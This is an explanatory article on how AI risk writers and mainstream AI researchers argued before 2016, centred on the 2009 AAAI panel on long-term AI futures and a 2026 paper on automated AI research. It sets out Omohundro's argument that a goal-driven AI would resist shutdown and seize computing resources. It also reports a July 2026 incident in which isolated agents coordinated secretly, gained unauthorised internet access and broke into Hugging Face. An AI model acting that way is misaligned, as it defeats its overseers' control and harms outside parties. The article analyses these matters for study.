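# Public exchanges between AI risk thinkers and mainstream AI researchers before 2016

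## Who were the two groups, and what did they disagree about?

Before 2016, the idea that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe came mainly from a small circle of writers, most of whom did not work in the field of AI. These AI risk thinkers wrote about superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field. Mainstream AI researchers, who had established careers in universities and industry, mostly disagreed with them or ignored them. The two groups sometimes answered each other. They did so on a panel that AI's main scientific society convened in 2008–2009, in interviews, forum disputes and book reviews, and from 2014 in newspapers and live debates.

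### The two groups around 2008

The oldest organisation on the AI risk side was the Singularity Institute, a non-profit based on the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer without a university degree. He and two donors founded it in 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its purpose in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as lowering the risk of a catastrophe from runaway machine intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, with a wider remit covering threats to humanity in general. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and research associate of FHI, wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias. Many of its readers moved in 2009 to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of Yudkowsky's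 posts.

The other group was mainstream AI researchers. They included members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), people who published at its meetings and at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and researchers in computer science departments and industrial laboratories such as Microsoft Research. They took claims seriously when they came with a theorem or with a program whose performance others could measure. The AI risk thinkers wrote essays, because they could offer neither for a machine that did not exist.

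Some people fitted both descriptions. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wrote in his 2008 doctoral dissertation on machine superintelligence, completed at a Swiss AI institute, that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. David McAllester, a fellow of AAAI and professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design better versions of themselves. Steve Omohundro was a computer science professor at the University of Illinois before he wrote one of the central papers on AI risk. All three names come from *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a list that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2015 to rebut the claim that no real expert worried about AI risk. Alexander picked people for their strong statements, so the list doesn't show how common such views were.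 Several of the statements were also made years after 2008, so the overlap in 2008 was probably smaller than the list suggests.

Another community, the AGI researchers, tried to build artificial general intelligence directly, a program with the breadth of human ability. They were on the margins of academic AI. Ben Goertzel, one of their leaders, praised Yudkowsky's early book-length treatment of the subject, *Creating Friendly AI*, in an endorsement printed at the front. Yudkowsky also thanked Goertzel and twelve others for comments on his best-known paper on AI risk. Few of the thirteen had a record at the main AI conferences.

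### The argument

The starting point was a paper by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. The paper is usually dated 1965, though some copies of the volume are dated 1966. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

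That proviso sums up the later worry, but Good did not write as an alarmist. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's reasoning shows that improvement could feed on itself, but not how large each gain would be or whether the gains would shrink. Yudkowsky later illustrated this missing quantity with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. If each improvement sets off *k* further improvements on average, a single improvement leads to 1 + *k* + *k*² + … improvements in all, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. Yudkowsky used two values of *k*. At 0.9994, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements, and at 1.0006, the expected number grows without end. Steady outside work that pushes *k* past 1 could therefore produce a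 sudden leap.

Fermi could measure *k* for uranium, but nobody could measure it for programs that rewrite programs, or knew whether it would stay constant as the easy improvements ran out. At a *k* of 1.0006, activity doubles only about every 1,150 rounds, so the speed of the explosion depends on how long a round takes. Yudkowsky expected rounds to run at the speed of transistors. Someone who thinks each round needs new factories or long experiments will get much slower growth from the same equation.

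Omohundro took up a different gap: what such a machine would do. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, set out to refute the assumption that an AI with a harmless goal is itself harmless. He presented the argument in March 2008 at the first conference on AGI, in Memphis, and used a chess-playing robot as his example. Suppose that the robot's program scores every plan by the number of games it can expect to win under that plan:

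expected score of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × games won in it)

If someone switches the robot off next week, it wins no games after that. A plan that includes blocking the switch therefore scores higher, and the program selects it without any fear of death or ill will. A plan that takes over other people's computers also scores higher, because more computing power means better chess and the score doesn't count the owners' loss. Changing the scoring rule itself scores lower, because the program evaluates the change by its current rule. A robot rebuilt to play checkers, for example, would win fewer games of chess.

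Omohundro used the expected utility theorem from economics to argue that a machine would come to behave like this scoring program. An agent that violates certain rules of consistency can lose resources and get nothing for them. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gave the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who will pay for an endless round trip. An agent that obeys the rules behaves as if it were maximising an expected score. Omohundro inferred that a system able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove its inconsistencies one by one and end up behaving much like this, whatever its builders had started from.

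Omohundro qualified his conclusion. He called these tendencies drives because they would appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them, and he listed unusual cases in which a system would gain by changing its own goals, such as adopting a taste for revenge to make its threats credible. A more important limit was that his claim applied only to sufficiently advanced systems. A chess program of 2008 searched only through board positions, so no search, however deep, could produce a plan to protect its power supply. A mainstream researcher could accept every step of Omohundro's reasoning and still conclude that it did not apply to any program then in use. Some AGI researchers rejected it even for future machines. Mark Waser, for example, argued in 2008 that intelligent behaviour tends towards ethics.

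The third text joined these pieces into a case for action. Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft, which Oxford University Press published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) in a volume on global catastrophic risks that Bostrom co-edited. Yudkowsky was more careful than Omohundro about statements that cover all possible AIs. He wrote that the range of possible minds is so much wider than the human range that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He mocked the step from ability to intention as the "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy". A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that it would. By the same standard, an AI's ability to wipe out humanity does not show that it would try. He demanded that designers be able to say, on good grounds, what their particular system would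 bring about.

Yudkowsky doubted that they could, and gave an example. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should learn to recognise human happiness in faces, voices and gestures, and then treat it as their reward. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the trained recogniser also accepted a tiny picture of a smiley face. While the machine is weak, it can get a high score only by pleasing people, so it passes every test. Once it is strong enough to rearrange matter, it can make trillions of the pictures instead. Hibbard replied that the analogy did not hold for this kind of learning in general. Even so, if the rest of Yudkowsky's picture is right, programmers can correct a mistaken goal only while the machine is weaker than they are, and the mistake may not show until it is stronger.

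Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. People will eventually build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines.
2. From there machine intelligence may rise very fast, perhaps too fast for anyone to step in.
3. For almost any goal, a system that capable has reasons to protect itself and its goal and to gather resources.
4. A mistake in the goal is then beyond repair.
5. So people must learn how to specify the goals before they build the machine.

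Yudkowsky called the knowledge needed for the last step "Friendly AI", a term that also covers the resulting machine.

### Four points of dispute

People who rejected "the singularity" (a loose name for the moment when smarter-than-human machines change the world beyond prediction) often rejected quite different parts of this chain. Most of the disagreement was about four points.

**Timing** is the question of how soon human-level AI will arrive. A person can decline to answer it and still accept the rest of the argument about AI risk. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the field's standard textbook, argued on his website, without giving a date, that AI is likely to succeed, that unconstrained success brings huge risks and huge benefits, and that researchers should therefore ask what they can do now. He answered people who saw no risk for centuries with the example of the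 physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that experts can be badly wrong about how far off a technology is, but not that they are wrong about AI, and experts have predicted technologies too early at least as often.

**Speed** is the question of how fast machine intelligence would rise once it got going, and whether one project could leave everyone else behind. A slow rise spread over many competitors would leave time to notice and correct errors. Hanson took large, sudden changes in economic growth seriously, counting three in human history, but he did not believe that one project would leave the rest behind. In posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), his test case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build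 computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools did too little to improve the human brains that were designing them. One failed team cannot settle the matter, because the AI in dispute would improve the intelligence that does the designing.

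**Goals** is the question of whether an advanced machine's aims would be bad for people. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted nearly all the earlier points. He predicted human-level machines by 2040 and machines that surpass people by 2050, and he expected human dominance to end. He welcomed this because he regarded intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. His forecast was as radical as the Singularity Institute's, but he disagreed with the institute about what counts as a catastrophe.

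**Usefulness** concerns whether anyone can do worthwhile work on the problem now. McAllester called the prospect of self-improving machines "incredibly dangerous" and thought it prudent to consider Friendly AI. On timing, he liked to repeat an estimate of between five and five hundred years, which he had heard from John McCarthy, one of the field's founders. But he also held that the early stages of AGI would be safe and would serve as a test bed, leaving time to think about the more dangerous stages later. McAllester was a supporter of AI risk work, as Slate Star Codex describes him, but his view removes the urgency from Yudkowsky's last step. It also assumes that AGI would develop slowly enough for the safe period to be useful as a test bed.

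### Why AI researchers distrusted large claims

By 2008 AI researchers had fifty years of experience with predictions this large. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, predicted that ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems that included language, abstraction and self-improvement. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Such promises attracted funding, which was later cut. After a harshly critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government withdrew support from most university AI research, and the American military's research agency cut its spending in the same years. A second boom, in programs that encoded the knowledge of human experts, collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Researchers call these downturns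 AI winters. Afterwards many of them described their work as machine learning, robotics or pattern recognition and avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence".

In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularised the term "singularity", quoted the forecast in Good's paper that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. By 2008 that deadline had passed, and machines still struggled with things that a small child does easily. In July 2009 a newspaper article on the field's progress opened with a robot that could open doors and plug itself in.

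In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of AAAI, gave another reason for suspicion. He said that technologists were replacing religion and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will carry the faithful up to heaven. He had in mind a mixed group that included Ray Kurzweil, who promised longer lives and greater wealth from ultrasmart machines, and people who feared those machines. To a researcher with no reason to read further, Yudkowsky's warnings and Kurzweil's promises looked like one movement, and the name "Singularity Institute" did not help distinguish them.

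Yudkowsky knew this history and drew the opposite lesson from it. He thought AI researchers had embarrassed themselves because people easily believe they understand intelligence when they do not. A researcher who trusts that a future machine will turn out friendly could be making the same mistake as the optimists of 1956. He also said the AI winters had left a taboo in the field on talking about human-level AI, and a stronger one on claiming any ability that a running program had not demonstrated. Anyone who claimed to work on Friendly AI therefore seemed to be boasting of a design powerful enough to need it. He presented this account as speculation, based on what AI researchers had told him in person rather than on a survey or published study.

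## What did the AAAI panel of 2008–2009 examine and conclude?

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, commissioned a panel of AI researchers to study the long-term effects of their field on society, including whether people might lose control of intelligent machines. He told The New York Times that AAAI would eventually have had to make "some sort of statement or assessment", because technologists and people worried about intelligent machines were speaking up more. The panel worked for about a year and ended up sceptical of an intelligence explosion. Its chairs published this conclusion without the arguments for it, and at least two of the people who ran the study had reservations.

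### The task and the members

The panel's terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, covered "the nature and timing of potential AI successes", including the prospect that machines would match or surpass human abilities in various respects. The panel was also to respond to concerns about the loss of human control, consider the economic, legal and ethical effects of capable machines, and judge the value of research guidelines and of policies that would constrain how autonomous systems behave.

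The terms of reference traced the concern to Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, popular films, and Isaac Asimov's stories about robots that must obey built-in laws. They did not cite anyone from the Singularity Institute or FHI, or mention Omohundro's paper. The panel's report was to cover "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". That phrase leaves open whether the concern is justified, but it already describes the concern as an anxiety.

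AAAI lists 25 panel members. Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University were the co-chairs, and David McAllester, Milind Tambe and David Waltz each chaired a subgroup. The other members were Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Manuela Veloso, Sheila McIlraith, Margaret Boden, Michael Wellman, Craig Boutilier, Peter Stone, Greg Cooper, Diana Spears, Tom Dean, Edwina Rissland, Toru Ishida, David Parkes, Sarit Kraus and Alan Mackworth. The panel met in person once. Ng later became known in this debate for comparing fear of superintelligence with fear of overpopulation on Mars.

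No panel member worked for the Singularity Institute or FHI, and McAllester was the closest to their view. The panel was therefore well qualified to judge what the programs of 2009 could do, but none of its members worked mainly on the argument it had to assess.

The members split into three subgroups. AAAI's names for them differ a little from the ones that the chairs used in their report.

| Chair | Name on AAAI's page | Name in the chairs' report |
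|---|---|---|
| David McAllester | Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines | Pace, Concerns, Control |
| Milind Tambe | Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing | Shorter-Term Challenges |
| David Waltz | Ethical and Legal Challenges | Ethical and Legal Issues |

The most important change is in the second row. Tambe's group began with a question about when disruptive advances might come, but the chairs reported its work under a heading about the near future.

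The panel held discussions by email and phone for several months, then met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, in February 2009. AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February and The New York Times to 25 February. AAAI's dates are probably right, because it organised the meeting and they fall on a weekend. On 15 July Horvitz and Selman moderated a one-hour briefing at the IJCAI conference in Pasadena. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) lists six speakers: Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. The list includes two of the three subgroup chairs but not McAllester, whose group had dealt with loss of control. The New York Times article appeared on 25 July and the chairs' report in August.

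### The report of August 2009

Horvitz and Selman (2009) signed *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* as the panel's chairs and called it an interim report. It runs to a few pages and summarises discussions among 25 people in phrases such as "overall skepticism", "a shared sense" and "some panelists". The panel apparently held no vote, and the chairs gave no counts, probabilities or dates. The report opens with the panel's enthusiasm for what AI would do for healthcare, transport, education, commerce and science.

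McAllester's subgroup dealt with the long-term fears. Horvitz and Selman introduced these as concerns of lay people, popularised by decades of science fiction about robots out of control. They placed Ray Kurzweil at the utopian end of popular opinion and people who feared the "rise of intelligent machines" at the other. Neither description fits the essays of the AI risk thinkers, in which a machine can do great harm without hostility.

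The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The chairs said that the members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, but did not say which writing. They described the idea as the possibility that computers one day begin to design computers more intelligent than themselves. This description does not specify a speed, so it covers both a process in which each new generation takes ten years and one that finishes within a week.

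Some panelists recommended more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to describe different classes of "accelerating intelligences". The chairs wrote that this technical work would probably give a better understanding of how likely such events were and what risks each variant carried. The subgroup also suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and sharing the rationale for scientists' "overall comfort", so that attention could return to shorter-term challenges that people could act on. A person can reasonably think a vague scenario improbable, but it is harder to tell the public so while asking for research into what the scenario is and how probable it is. The two recommendations may come from different people, since the chairs credited the call for a definition to "some panelists".

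One of the panel's findings was closer to the views of the AI risk thinkers than the report's tone suggests. The chairs recorded a shared sense that it would be valuable to research ways of understanding and verifying "the range of behaviors of complex computational systems", to minimise unexpected outcomes. Verification means proving, or checking systematically, that a system stays within stated limits. The panel therefore partly agreed that such research would be useful, but its members had ordinary complex software in mind as much as any future superintelligence, and they did not present the work as urgent.

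The second subgroup saw more work to do. It wanted AI methods that protect privacy while still letting services adapt to their users, and systems that work alongside people, hand control back and forth smoothly, and explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties. Its gravest concern was deliberate misuse, such as malware that might one day learn about individuals from many sources over a long period and then secretly act against them. Horvitz and Selman knew of no such case, but the panel thought it wise to invest in security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence of one appeared.

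The panel thus accepted preparing for a danger that nobody had yet observed if it came from criminals or hostile governments. For machines that escape control without any criminal behind them, it recommended general work on verification and a campaign of reassurance. This difference is defensible, because malware that learns combines two things that existed in 2009, malware and machine learning, whereas a machine that redesigns itself had no working precursor. But the chairs did not explain the difference.

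Waltz's subgroup looked at systems that might make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as those about medical treatment or weapons targeting. It asked who would be liable when such a system did something harmful that nobody had foreseen, and whether existing law was adequate. It also discussed machines that imitate feelings. A system that appears to care for a person but feels nothing raises psychological and ethical questions, and the group wanted ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars to help with them.

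### The missing reasons

Horvitz and Selman did not explain why the panel thought an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control improbable. They did not answer Omohundro's argument about self-protection or Yudkowsky's about mistaken goals. They also did not use Hanson's case against a sudden leap, which would have supported their scepticism about speed. LessWrong members commented on the gap when they came across the report.

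The closest thing to a reason is in a passage on the choice of Asilomar. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genetic material between organisms, while a moratorium had halted some of the work. Horvitz and Selman wanted a report as crisp and readable as the biologists' report. They insisted that the similarity ended there, because the biologists faced fast and urgent developments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and AI scientists openly called its pace somewhat disappointing. Some panelists thought that any sense of urgency came from non-experts, and the chairs mentioned a book and a forthcoming film, both titled *The Singularity is Near*.

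Slow progress is a good reason to expect that human-level AI is a long way off, but it gives little evidence about whether a machine able to improve its own design would do so quickly, or whether it would keep the goals its makers intended. The AI risk thinkers had tried to argue for these later steps. The panel's stated conclusion covers speed and goals as well as timing, but its only visible argument is about timing.

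In August 2009 the chairs wrote that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and The New York Times had reported that one was expected later that year. There is no sign that it ever appeared. As of 2026, AAAI's page on the study links to the chairs' report, slides from the IJCAI briefing and the newspaper article, and the link to the chairs' report no longer includes the word "interim". Microsoft Research, where Horvitz worked, also lists only the interim report among its publications. The few pages from August 2009 are therefore probably all that the public has of the panel's reasoning.

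### The newspaper version

Many more people must have learned of the panel from John Markoff's article in The New York Times than from the report. Markoff wrote it before the chairs had published anything, and he had learned of Good's paper from an interview with Horvitz. He described computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of human control. Horvitz told him that researchers might do some kinds of work in a high-security laboratory. The chairs' report does not express alarm or propose limiting or confining research.

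Later in his article, Markoff reported that the researchers "generally discounted" highly centralised superintelligences and the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet. This agrees in spirit with the panel's report, but the chairs listed different claims. Although the internet idea was popular, AI risk thinkers' arguments did not depend on it, so rejecting it did not answer Good's argument.

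The accounts also differ on jobs. According to Markoff, the scientists saw a legitimate concern that AI would destroy a widening range of jobs, and they had discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and service robots. Horvitz and Selman did not mention employment, although the terms of reference had asked about socioeconomic effects. Markoff was also more definite about weapons. He wrote that the researchers agreed that robots able to kill autonomously either already existed or soon would, while the chairs mentioned weapons targeting only as one example of a high-stakes decision.

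The two accounts also differ on why AAAI met at Asilomar. Markoff thought that AAAI had chosen the site to evoke the biologists' meeting. In August, the chairs acknowledged the symbolism but said they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was "a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They took care to play down a comparison that made AI sound like a dangerous technology.

Tom Mitchell, a panel member and professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told Markoff that he went to Asilomar optimistic about AI and convinced that Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He thought the same of predictions by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had warned about the technology. The meeting changed Mitchell's mind about privacy, and he left wanting to speak out more, particularly about the amount of data that companies and others collect on people's lives. He did not say that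 it had changed his mind about superintelligence.

Paul Berg, the Nobel laureate who had organised the 1975 meeting, advised scientists to engage the public early. In the debate over genetically modified food, he said, the sides had become entrenched and talked "right past each other". The AAAI panel did address the public, at least in writing, but it divided the people it meant to address into utopians and people frightened by films. That was a poor basis for a conversation with anyone who had a worked-out argument.

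### Disagreement inside the panel

The report's phrase "overall skepticism" covered a wider range of opinion than a reader would guess. A participant in a January 2011 LessWrong discussion of the mainstream view of AI risk had emailed McAllester to ask whether the panel had made any progress in "sharing the rationale". McAllester replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he thought nobody should dismiss the possibility of an "AI chain reaction" in the next few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen."

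McAllester had chaired the subgroup that produced the sceptical findings and was one of the people best placed to know the panel's discussions, yet he disagreed with its headline finding on timing and probability. He did not agree with the Singularity Institute on every point either, since he was working to bring about the event it feared. He expressed his dissent in a private email, which he allowed his correspondent to post. The report contains no minority opinion.

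Horvitz also expressed less certainty in an interview with NPR, the American public radio network, than in the text he signed. He doubted that anything like the virtual receptionists he had developed could lead to a machine that takes over the world, and compared the idea to expecting a kite to evolve into a Boeing 747 on its own. But when the reporter asked if he therefore found the singularity ridiculous, he said no. He said there had been "a mix of views" and that he had "mixed feelings" himself.

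The comparison with the kite is a better argument than anything in the report because it gives a reason. Small improvements do not turn present programs into something else, just as they do not turn a kite into an aeroplane, which somebody has to invent first. Good and Yudkowsky would have agreed about receptionists, but their scenario starts after people have built a machine that can do AI research. The comparison shows only that no such machine existed yet. Two dissenting or hesitant people out of 25 do not overturn the panel's majority, but one chaired the whole study and the other chaired the subgroup on control.

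### From the panel to the One Hundred Year Study

The next few years brought small changes in who spoke to whom. At the 2013 IJCAI conference, Stuart Russell chaired a session called "The Future of AI: What If We Succeed?". The speakers included Sebastian Thrun, who had been at Asilomar and had since worked on Google's driverless car, and Anders Sandberg of FHI, which AAAI had not given a similar place in 2009. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath who also spoke, recalled about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013).

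Horvitz wanted a study that would last longer than a year. In early 2014 he proposed a century-long programme to colleagues at Stanford University, and Stanford accepted it in June. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced the programme back to the AAAI panel, which he thought had raised too many questions to address in a single setting. Under his plan, a standing committee recruits a study panel every five years, the panel works for a year, and Stanford keeps the results in a public archive. Barbara Grosz of Harvard, one of the 25 members of the AAAI panel, became chair of the standing committee. In her IJCAI 2015 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz also gave the "AAAI Asilomar Study" as the programme's root.

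Horvitz's 2014 memo lists eighteen topics, including loss of control. The entry on that topic describes the fear more accurately than the 2009 report had. It mentions superintelligences that "do not act in accordance with human wishes" and distinguishes a slow, insidious development from a fast one. The chairs had written in 2009 that such outcomes were unlikely, but Horvitz instead asked whether they are possible, how they might come about, and what research would help people understand and prevent them.

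He reopened the question of loss of control but kept part of the earlier framing. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted," he wrote, and he thought studies could calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or by suggesting ways to make them less likely. Under the heading of communication, he asked whether anxiety about machines taking control might slow or stop valuable research. He also expected the harm from delays in bringing useful AI to hospitals and roads to keep outweighing the harms that others worried about, including loss of control.

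The entry on safety and autonomy extends the panel's idea of verification to whether a system could recognise that it does not know enough to act and turn to a person for help. Horvitz wrote that progress on such methods would have implications for the concern about losing control. This connected the panel's practical recommendation to the fear the panel had set aside, a connection the 2009 report made only loosely.

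### Selman's account of the change

Bart Selman, the other co-chair, described the shift in opinion more openly in January 2015. In a set of slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the general sentiment in 2009 favoured careful study with "no high urgency for immediate action". Warnings of risk had come from outside AI, and the panel had found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". This is the clearest explanation of the panel's scepticism that either chair gave, but it mostly concerns who gave the warnings and how they sounded, and does not identify which step in their argument was wrong.

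Five years later, Selman continued, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating. He attributed this mainly to advances in machine perception. For fifty years, researchers had built methods for planning, reasoning and learning on the assumption that something else would tell the machine what was around it. Stanley, the driverless car Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind" in this sense. By 2015, machines were beginning to see and hear, so researchers could connect the old methods to the real world.

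The cause was deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data. Selman said that the central ideas dated to the mid-1980s but had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work. He admitted that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had abandoned neural networks. He also mentioned crowd-labelled data, large engineering teams such as the one behind IBM's question-answering system Watson, and unprecedented commercial interest.

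The admission weakens the 2009 report more than any outside criticism. The report's only visible argument was that progress had been disappointingly slow, and the pace changed within five years for reasons that most experts had not foreseen. Selman did not claim that this made an intelligence explosion likely. He listed serious unknowns, including common sense, and gave the example of a sentence about a large ball that crashed through a table because "it" was made of Styrofoam. A person knows that "it" is the table, but Selman was unsure whether machines could reach that kind of understanding. His "good fraction" was an impression, not a survey result.

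These researchers began to consider the arguments of Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro because of a set of working programs. The arguments had not changed between 2009 and 2015. Better image recognition did not make them more valid, but it made their first step, that people will build a machine good enough to design machines, seem less remote. That was enough for people who trusted measurable results to consider the remaining steps.

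Selman, a co-chair of the AAAI panel, saw no agreement on what to do. The biologists at Asilomar had faced immediate risks to themselves and the public, which physical containment substantially reduced, but AI has no equivalent form of containment. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that banning the underlying techniques would be harder because face recognition already existed and cars needed autonomy. He preferred built-in safeguards, either provable constraints on what a system does or a separate AI module that monitors another as it runs. He called this programme of work "Friendly AI by design", using Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI", and credited Russell with the idea.

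### The intelligence explosion paper of 2026

In June 2026, Horvitz returned to the subject in a *Science* editorial, written with Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL, on the gap between what AI can do and what people understand of it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*, reported Horvitz's view that the window for understanding AI is narrowing. According to Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết*, one trend that worried him and West was the growing ability of AI systems to design and improve other AI systems. The panel's chairs had described the intelligence explosion in almost the same terms in 2009.

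In September he was one of 22 authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which argued that automated AI research might set one off and that governments should prepare. His co-authors included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Sheila McIlraith, another member of the 2009 panel. They signed in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reported.

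Chan and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Unlike the 2009 wording, this definition includes speed. They focused on software because a better AI system can immediately start work on its successor, whereas new chips need factories.

The scale comes from running many copies of an AI system. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for up to eight hours of work. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of some 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. The estimate allows for an error of a factof ten either way, and assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost about as much to run as present ones.

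Whether so many automated researchers would cause an explosion depends on how quickly good ideas run out. The model in the paper is

growth in software quality = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where *A* is the quality of the software, *E* the amount of research labour, λ the gain from extra labour, and β the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. Once AI systems do all the research, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. The percentage growth of *A* then varies with A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement speeds up the next. The authors call the ratio λ/β the "returns to research effort", or *r*, and the threshold is *r* = 1.

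This number plays much the same role as the *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's nuclear pile, but researchers have tried to estimate it from data. The paper took central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from a study of three subfields of AI. Averaged over the three, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

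Chan and colleagues attached many reservations to this result. The 90% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 90% probability on the model's assumptions, run from 0.73 to 2.09, from 0.38 to 2.71 and from 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three therefore include values of *r* below 1, at which progress would slow down. The underlying study used the number of people publishing papers as a rough measure of labour. Computing power also grew quickly in the years that supplied the data, so the estimates may credit software with gains that came from hardware. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, could push the true value up. In any case, physical limits mean that *r* must eventually fall below 1.

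Besides diminishing returns, the authors discussed three other frictions. Experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and a long training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. The evidence on computing power is mixed, and there is no direct evidence on training time. The authors also wrote that productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems were probably getting close.

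They cited a loss of control in July 2026 as evidence of weak oversight, and saw human extinction as the extreme end of what a wider loss of control could bring. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other, coordinated through an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The 2009 panel had expected AI break-ins to come from criminals and hostile governments, but no person had ordered this attack. It was still a long way from a superintelligence acting against humanity.

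The paper does not measure how far the field as a whole has moved. AAAI's president chose the 2009 panel from the field's leading researchers to consider a question, whereas the 2026 paper's authors joined because they agreed on an answer. Only two of the panel's 25 members signed the paper, and their signatures are no evidence of what the other 23 think. The paper also drew on a broader group than the panel, including economists, a philosopher and people from institutes that work on AI policy.

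The panel had suggested telling outsiders that radical outcomes were unlikely. Chan and colleagues instead asked governments to consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research they have automated, partly to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. Regulators would need a test for when one has begun, which Chan and colleagues did not have. In a note at the end, they called a precise definition of "intelligence explosion" "tricky" and left it to future work, as some members of the AAAI panel had done in 2009.

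## How did AI risk thinkers respond to the panel?

The AI risk thinkers' fullest recorded response is an argument in the comments of a web page. In November 2009, three months after the chairs' report came out, LessWrong members gathered questions for Yudkowsky in *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. They voted on the questions for a week, and he later answered thirty of them on video. Hanson asked why most academic experts in fields that overlap with Friendly AI did not accept Yudkowsky's main claims after considering his main arguments. The two were soon arguing about the AAAI panel, and then about when disagreement from experts is a reason to change one's mind.

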